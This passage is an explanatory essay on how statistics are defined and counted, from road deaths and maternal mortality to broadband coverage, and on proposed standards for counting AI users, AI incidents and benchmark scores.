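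Countries that share a time limit may still count different crashes. The United States and Canada register only crashes involving a motor vehicle, so a cyclist who dies after hitting another cyclist is missing from their figures. Within one country, the police, hospitals and insurers may report different totals because their records aren't linked, according to the World Health Organization (WHO, 2019). WHO makes its own estimates using the 30-day definition, and for some low- and middle-income countries these are far above the official count (PIARC's *The impact on public health*).

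### The pregnancy checkbox

WHO defines a maternal death as one that occurs during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end, from a condition that the pregnancy or its management caused or worsened. The definition excludes accidental and incidental causes. Doctors in the United States often failed to mention a pregnancy on the death certificate, and early studies found that the records missed as many as half of maternal deaths. The standard certificate therefore gained a checkbox for recent pregnancy in 2003, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *How NCHS Measures Maternal Deaths*.

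The checkbox helped identify more real cases, but doctors also ticked it by mistake. NYU Langone's *Maternal Death Rates May Be Overestimated* reports that they certified hundreds of women aged 70 or over as pregnant or recently pregnant. Even a low error rate has a large effect because maternal deaths are rare. Suppose 100,000 women die in a year, 500 of them from maternal causes, and the old certificates identify only 250 of those. If the checkbox identifies all 500, but doctors also tick it wrongly for 0.5 percent of the other 99,500 women, that adds about 498 false cases. The count then rises from 250 to 998, although the true number of maternal deaths is still 500.

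States adopted the checkbox at different times between 2003 and 2017, which made the national trend even harder to interpret. The national rate could rise simply because another state had changed its form. The National Center for Health Statistics had good reason to stop publishing the rate after 2007, but it resumed only when every state used the checkbox, which left policymakers without an official figure for about a decade.

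HealthDay's *Pregnancy Checkbox on Death Certificates Tied to Increase in Reported Rates* describes a study that attributes 6.78 deaths per 100,000 live births to the checkbox, or 66 percent of the rise from 2000 to 2019. That leaves about 3.5 deaths per 100,000 unexplained. A subheading in CIDRAP's *Death certificate changes inflate US maternal fatalities*, which covers the same study, mentions a "66% increase in rates", but 66 percent is the checkbox's share of the increase. CIDRAP also reports that maternal mortality was largely stable outside the pandemic, though the study's adjusted rates for those years ranged from 6.75 to 10.24, a difference of about 50 percent between the lowest and the highest.

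Since 2018 the agency has ignored the checkbox for women aged 45 or over unless the stated cause of death also mentions pregnancy. Researchers quoted in Axios' *Maternal death rates may be sharply overstated* (2024) argue that the system still counts incidental deaths, such as those from car accidents. The agency says it never counts deaths from injuries. But both sides' figures show a sharp rise in 2021, during the pandemic. Every state used the same form by then, so the checkbox's introduction can't explain the rise.

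### Linking old and new figures

Producing the old and new figures together for a period would have prevented much of this confusion. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians recommends testing the effect of a change before making it and publishing both series for at least a year afterwards. The US Census Bureau had no such overlap when it reworded its AI question, so it could not directly measure the effect of the new wording.

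Even when two series overlap, statisticians have to decide how to link them. Suppose a country has 3 million people on its old unemployment register and 2.81 million on a new one, a difference of 190,000 or 6.3 percent. Some years earlier, the old register had 1.5 million. Subtracting 190,000 gives 1.31 million for the earlier year, but subtracting 6.3 percent gives about 1.41 million. The first method is better if the change removed a fixed number of people, and the second if it removed a constant share. A longer overlap helps to show which is more accurate.

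An agency that did not run its old and new methods together can sometimes estimate the effect of the change afterward. States adopted the pregnancy checkbox at different times, which distorted the official trend in maternal mortality. Rossen, Womack and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends*, used those different dates to estimate what the national rate would have been from 1999 to 2017 if no state had used the checkbox, and if every state had. The estimates depend on the assumptions in their model.

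The FCC's broadband figures also have a break. In 2024 the FCC raised its minimum speed from 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads to 100 and 20. Its report that year used the new location data for December 2022 but the old block data for 2018 to 2021, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted 2024 Section 706 Report* (2024). So a comparison of 2021 with 2022 mixes new construction with a new way of counting. A later comparison avoids that problem by using the new map for both figures. The number of locations without land-based service at 100 and 20 megabits fell by 64.2 percent from the June 2022 map, to 4.4 million (FCC, 2026).

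Readers can allow for a break in a data series only if they know about it. The labour statisticians' resolution therefore urges countries to publish their definitions, coverage, sample sizes, response rates and adjustment methods with the results. Countries that depart from the international definition should explain how and, where possible, publish the main totals under both definitions.

### Who chooses the definition

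The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) aims to keep governments and other interested parties from choosing convenient methods. Its ten principles require agencies to publish useful statistics impartially and to choose methods according to "strictly professional considerations". Agencies must explain their sources and methods, and they may comment publicly when somebody misuses their figures. The principles also encourage agencies to use international definitions and to weigh quality, speed, cost and the burden on respondents when choosing a source.

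A national agency can resist pressure more easily if an international body has already set the definition. A British minister could alter the claimant count by changing who had to sign on for benefits, but could not change the ILO's three tests. The principles also protect decisions that please the government. Holt refused to estimate unemployment under the 1979 rules, which spared ministers an embarrassing number, but he gave a professional reason that critics could examine.

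The resolution has no penalties for governments that ignore it, and it covers official statistics rather than everything a government publishes. The FCC, for example, is a regulator that reports on the results of its own policies. When its chairman announced the 2026 broadband figures, he credited President Trump's policies. The announcement included a 43 percent fall in the number of people without fast land-based service over the two years to June 2025, but about 19 of those 24 months came before Trump returned to office.

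Commercial pressure is harder to remove when companies hold the data. Operators supply subscription figures and broadband providers report their own coverage because nobody else has complete records. Governments can still define the unit, check a sample and let outsiders challenge individual entries, as the 2020 broadband law requires.

### The limits of a common definition

Agreeing on statistical standards takes a long time. The 2013 labour standard replaced one from 1982 after five years of consultation, according to the UN Statistics Division. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians amended it ten years later (*Resolution to amend the 19th ICLS resolution concerning statistics of work*, 2023). The UN principles began as a regional text in 1992 and reached the General Assembly 22 years later (Statistics Poland, *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*).

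A common definition can also suit some countries poorly. Under the labour standard, a farmer who works 50 hours a week is employed if they sell most of the crop, but not if they grow it mainly to feed their family. In the second case they are outside the labour force altogether, unless they are also looking for paid work. The distinction makes sense for measuring the job market, but it leaves much of the work in a poor farming region out of the employment rate. To cover this work, the resolution calls for countries to report subsistence farmers separately, which keeps the main series comparable.

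Thresholds can become outdated too. The FCC kept its 2015 minimum broadband speed for nine years while people's use of the internet changed. Updating the threshold more often would have kept it relevant but created more breaks in the series.

Common definitions last longest when the thing they describe doesn't change much. Countries could agree on a 30-day limit for road deaths because death is unambiguous and most crash victims who die do so soon. Serious injuries are harder to define, and the European Commission didn't choose a Europe-wide definition until 2013. The definition of an internet user has lasted because it describes what a person does, on any device. Its examples still include the personal digital assistant, an older kind of pocket computer, but ITU did not have to change the definition when people switched to smartphones.

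## What measurement bodies and incident databases should adopt

Countries have no duty to count AI incidents by the OECD's definition, and there seems to be no international definition of an AI user or deployment. Researchers and public bodies have proposed rules for parts of the problem, but most of these rules are voluntary or still in draft.

### A common incident report

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 pieces of information that an incident report could contain. They collected 88 candidates from four sources, including AIID and the OECD's portal on product recalls, and kept the ten that appeared in at least three. They then added 19 others they considered essential. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD, approved the framework in December 2024. It is voluntary, and the OECD encourages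 national authorities to test it.

Only seven of the 29 items are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the person reporting, the AI system's role, the type of harm and its severity. The date, the country, the system's name and version, and the number of people harmed are all optional. Two reports could therefore include every mandatory item without showing whether they concern the same event, or whether it happened this year. The list also has no incident number to link reports of the same event.

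A short form makes sense because a member of the public may not know which version of a model a company was running, but the form could still ask for the date and version every time and accept "unknown" as an answer. National authorities can make that change themselves, because the framework lets them add mandatory items.

Sidhu and colleagues take a similar approach in their 2026 reporting template. Reporters mark each date, and the numbers of users and other people affected, as known, estimated or unknown. The body that receives the first report assigns an ID, which later reports on the same incident also use. A company that reports three injuries in January can then correct the figure to five in March without adding a second incident. But the template requires the model's name and version, which companies can provide more easily than the public can.

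The same researchers propose guidelines for how companies should monitor incidents after releasing a system. Companies would record how many alerts proved false and how many incidents their alerts missed, and would log changes to alert thresholds. The log would be especially useful to anyone counting incidents, because if a company lowered a threshold and found twice as many incidents the next month, the log would show a possible break in series. Sidhu and colleagues offer the template and guidelines as starting points, and no regulator appears to have adopted them.

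Neither proposal settles how to count a repeated failure, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If one faulty model gives 500 people the same dangerous advice, a database could record one incident or 500. Recording one incident with 500 people affected would preserve both figures.

### A standard form of question

Mengesha and colleagues, who needed a precise question to estimate chatbot conversations about self-harm, propose one format for all incident statistics: among *subjects* that *are exposed*, how many *events* per *period*? They adapted it from the format doctors use to frame clinical questions. For example, an analyst could ask, "Among automated cars driving on US public roads, how many crashes that set off an airbag occur per calendar year?" That wording fixes the unit, the population, the threshold and the period before anyone looks at the data.

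The format also exposes weak denominators. Suppose 100 million adults own phones, criminals call 1 million of them using a cloned voice, and 10,000 lose money. The fraud rate is 0.01 percent of phone owners but 1 percent of the people called. If criminals call twice as many people and the share who lose money halves, the rate among phone owners stays the same. Mengesha and colleagues had to use the whole population at risk to classify the trend in voice-clone fraud, because nobody records how many people criminals target. They acknowledge that this denominator is weak.

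They also surveyed 44 professionals who work on AI risk. Ninety percent rated the project's aims as needed or greatly needed, and 80 percent said they would apply the methods. This is modest evidence of demand, since 29 of the 44 had already agreed to be consulted about the project. But the format takes almost no effort to adopt, and it lets two organisations keep different definitions while showing readers where those definitions differ.

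### Closer questions about adoption

Bick and his co-authors at the St. Louis Fed want the US and European surveys of AI adoption by firms to converge over time. They concede that this is "easier said than done" and have not proposed a common questionnaire. The agencies would have to agree on both the reference period and the list of technologies. Survey forms reproduced by Goldschlag show that the Census Bureau's regular question covers two weeks, while its 2025–26 supplement asked about use in each business function over six months. The longer period may therefore explain part of the higher rate that the supplement found.

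Each agency could test a shared question on part of its sample without ending its own series. The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 firms at a time and gets at least 20,000 answers, a response rate of 10 to 15 percent. If a random half of the firms got a European-style question, each version would have about 10,000 answers or more. At an adoption rate of 20 percent, chance would typically move each result by less than one percentage point, before allowing for weighting. Such a test would easily have detected an effect as large as the seven-point rise that followed the 2025 rewording.

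Goldschlag made 11 recommendations for the Economic Innovation Group in June 2026, four of which bear directly on these counts:

- The Census Bureau should ask about AI every year in its Annual Business Survey, which covers at least 300,000 firms, and run its detailed AI supplement more often.
- The Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of more than 65,000 households, should ask people about their use of AI at work and at home.
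- AI companies should share data on their business customers with statistical agencies under strict confidentiality.
- Large AI companies should use one method to classify what people do with their products.

The household questions deserve priority because they avoid duplicate accounts and need no cooperation from AI companies. The Annual Business Survey offers more detail but is slow. The Bureau asked firms in 2023 about their use of AI from 2020 to 2022 and did not release the answers until autumn 2024.

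These are a researcher's proposals, but they have some political support. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls on the main statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labour market, and two bills in Congress would combine work on measuring AI in one research hub.

### Rules for capability scores

Public bodies have done more to standardise test scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted voluntary practices for automated benchmarks and invited comments until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents researchers' findings on how reliable AI agents are.

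CAISI also works with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the UK in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group that used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to NIST, the members met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on automated testing. In July 2026 the network published guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, that still cited the American draft.

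The guidance advises testers to record the model's version, the settings, the number of attempts and how those attempts were combined into one score. Testers should also record which company served the model, because two companies can run the same model in ways that materially change its abilities. Each test should have a version number that changes when the test's design changes significantly.

Another rule is to tune prompts on one set of questions and report results on another. Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true score is 50 percent. If the results are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 59 percent on average, through luck alone. Testing the chosen prompt on a second set of questions would remove that advantage.

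The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results and gives little detail on testing agents, so it does not settle how to read measures such as METR's time horizon. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a separate NIST publication, addresses one problem of interpretation. It introduces methods for estimating "generalized accuracy", meaning how well a model would do on similar questions outside the test. If a model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, its score on that test is exactly 80 percent, but as an estimate for similar questions, the score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. NIST tried its methods on 22 models and three benchmarks.

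NIST has also started testing models on data they could not have seen in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with models that process images as well as text.

The bodies that set wider international standards have done less about counting AI. ISO and the IEC have jointly published standards on AI terminology, management systems and risk. Sidhu and colleagues draw on these for their monitoring guidelines, but none of the standards they cite is about counting users or incidents.

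In March 2026 the UN Statistical Commission, which brings together national statistical offices, supported a new group on AI hosted by Rwanda's statistical institute. The group is examining whether official data are ready for AI systems to use, not how many people use AI. It is due to report back in 2027, according to the Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026). At the same meeting, the Commission adopted new international definitions for statistics on trade in goods and services. It could also adopt a definition of AI users if enough countries asked.

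### A minimum record for any AI count

These proposals overlap enough to form a short record that a publisher could attach to any count of AI:

| Item | What the publisher states | Closest existing proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What adds one to the total | The event in Mengesha and colleagues' question |
| Inclusion threshold | The least that a unit must do or suffer to count | The OECD framework's severity levels |
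| Reference period | Its length and its dates | Sidhu and colleagues' start, detection and end dates |
| Population | What the count should cover, and what it misses | The subjects in Mengesha and colleagues' question |
| Duplicates | How the publisher merges repeats, and how many probably remain | Sidhu and colleagues' incident IDs |
| Denominator | What a rate divides by, or "none" | The exposure in Mengesha and colleagues' question |
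| Source and its interest | Who counted, and what they stand to gain | The OECD framework's details of the person reporting |
| Version and changes | The date of the method, and the effect of any change | The International Network's version numbers |

Most publishers could fit this record into a footnote. The table below applies it to two familiar claims. The second has no named source, so we assume it refers to AIID's totals for 2024 and 2025.

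| Item | "1.2 billion weekly users" | "AI incidents rose this year" |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Accounts and browser cookies in 2025. Missing: whether that is still the rule | An incident, however many reports it has |
| Inclusion threshold | Missing: what someone must do to count | Alleged harm or near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience |
| Reference period | One week. Missing: which week | A calendar year. Missing for some entries: when the harm began |
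| Population | Missing: which products "collective" covers | Events in public sources. Missing: the share of all harms these represent |
| Duplicates | Missing: how many remain | Editors group reports of the same event, but some entries combine many cases |
| Denominator | None for the total. Missing: the number of people, for any claim about a share of the population | Missing: how much people used AI in each year |
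| Source and its interest | OpenAI, which was addressing developers and also sells advertising | AIID, which collects incidents so that others can learn from them |
| Version and changes | Missing: when OpenAI began to include logged-out visitors | Missing from the claim: the date of the totals, which AIID keeps revising |

OpenAI could fill nearly all the gaps in its column from its own records, though it would have to estimate the number of people. AIID can date its totals, but it cannot find out how much people used AI or how many harms never became public. A writer could still correct the second claim in one sentence: "AIID recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, but AI use also grew."

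### What databases can do alone

An incident database can give every incident a permanent number without anyone's permission. When editors merge two entries, the number of the removed entry should redirect to the entry they kept. A researcher with an older copy of the data could then tell whether an incident disappeared because the editors rejected it or because they had recorded it twice.

Databases can also keep separate fields for reports, incidents and people harmed. Suppose a database records a car crash with 12 reports and one person injured, a faulty benefits system with one report and 200 people harmed, and bad chatbot advice with three reports and an unknown number of people harmed. It would show 16 reports, three incidents and at least 201 people harmed. If it counted only reports, the crash would make up three quarters of the total.

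Measurement bodies and incident databases should date their definitions, and each incident entry should show whether harm occurred. Suppose a database records 90 harmful events and 30 near misses one year, then 100 harmful events and 20 near misses the next. If it stops including near misses in its total in the second year, the total falls from 120 to 100, although harmful events have risen by 11 percent. If each entry has a separate field for harm, anyone can calculate the total with and without near misses for both years.

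AIID hosts several schemes for classifying incidents, but none has been applied to the whole database, according to Sidhu and colleagues. A chart of incidents by type should therefore state what share of entries has been classified.

### What needs company data or a law

Even with better editing, incident databases will lack the number of people behind a set of accounts, the number of conversations a chatbot had, and the incidents that only a company's staff noticed. Regulators could fill part of this gap by publishing totals from the official reports they receive. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's serious-incident reports go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. California and New York don't require public disclosure either.

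Lawmakers could require each regulator to publish yearly totals of reports, incidents and people harmed, without naming companies. Very few developers fall under the California and New York laws, so readers might still guess which company had an incident. Those states may need to combine several years of data in each total.

Wei and Heim examined nine other industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, and found that eight had other reporting systems alongside independent databases. They also explain why several sources are useful. In US records of aircraft hitting wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent that somebody else had already submitted. Without a way to match reports, a database would count the second group more than once.

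Counting users requires a different kind of access. The European Commission can already set a method for counting active recipients under the Digital Services Act, and it could use that power to require an estimate of duplicates. In the United States, Goldschlag suggests that the Census Bureau could match AI companies' business customers to its own records, much as it already matches patents to firms. The bureau would have to reconcile different units here too, because a customer list may show a whole company, while official industry codes apply to each of its sites.

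### Objections to common rules

Early standards could lock in the wrong unit. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a classification by technology drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But if standards come late, countries may have to align reporting systems they have already set up, which Perset and colleagues argue would be costly and inefficient.

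The minimum record avoids much of this problem because publishers have to state their unit but can change it later. It does not make two counts comparable, which requires a shared definition. Agencies should start by defining things that are likely to last. "A person who used an AI assistant in the past week" will probably still make sense in ten years, but "a registered agent" may not.

Companies may also try to raise whatever measure they have to disclose. In the earlier invented log of 100 people, a company could get all 50 once-a-month users to open the product once a week by sending them a weekly notification. Weekly users would rise from 62 to 100, but average daily users would rise only from 26 to 31, and the average weekly user would be active on 2.2 days a week, down from 2.9. Publishing all three figures would show that the company had gained mostly light users. A company could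 still try to raise all three, but only by getting people to use the product more often.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading encourages testers to measure whatever a machine can easily score. Keeping test questions secret prevents models from memorising the answers but doesn't solve this problem. The network recommends defining what a test should measure before deciding whether to automate the grading, and checking automatic grades against human judgments on a representative sample.

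Most items in the minimum record describe a method and reveal nothing about sales. OpenAI published its rule on accounts and cookies in a research paper, and Meta gives investors an estimate of duplicates. Companies can fairly object that usage data are commercially sensitive, since a competitor could learn a lot from daily figures for each product and country. They could publish the more sensitive numbers as ranges. If OpenAI stated that 5 to 10 percent of its count were duplicates, readers would know that a count of 1.2 billion represented between 1.08 and 1.14 billion people, before allowing for shared accounts.

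Sharing data confidentially with a statistical agency would protect companies further, but the public would see less detail. The Census Bureau already withholds about 28 percent of the state-level figures from its business survey to avoid revealing individual firms' answers, according to Goldschlag. Sharing also puts users' privacy at risk, because someone may be able to identify them even in anonymised logs. Agencies should therefore ask for totals rather than logs where totals are enough.

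Small databases may lack the staff for any of this. AIID depends heavily on a small group. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. But at ten minutes per incident, completing a few extra fields for all 362 incidents of 2025 would take about 60 hours. Filling in all 29 items of the OECD framework, at an hour per incident, would take about nine working weeks. A database with little money should start with new entries and leave older ones until somebody needs them for a comparison.

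Incident databases would also benefit from more contributors from companies and governments. Wei and Heim found that AIID's top contributors come mostly from civil society, and they think incident databases need support from industry and government to improve safety. They cite as a model a US database of dam incidents that draws on federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations.

Different purposes need different definitions. A system meant to help engineers learn from mistakes should accept reports of minor near misses, but one that can lead to fines needs a stricter definition of an incident. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers. Goldschlag expects different ways of measuring AI to keep answering different questions even if agencies adopt all his recommendations.

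Measurement bodies and incident databases should publish several measures at once. A statistical office could use one survey to report the share of firms that use AI at all, the share that use it in production and the average hours of use per worker. An incident database could show separate counts of harmful events, near misses and people harmed. Each organisation should keep at least one measure unchanged for years, so that readers can follow a trend while the others are revised.

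Legal thresholds are an exception, because lawmakers must choose one count and define it precisely. They can still use other measures to check that choice. For example, figures on days or hours of use would show whether a threshold based on monthly users covered many services that people barely use.
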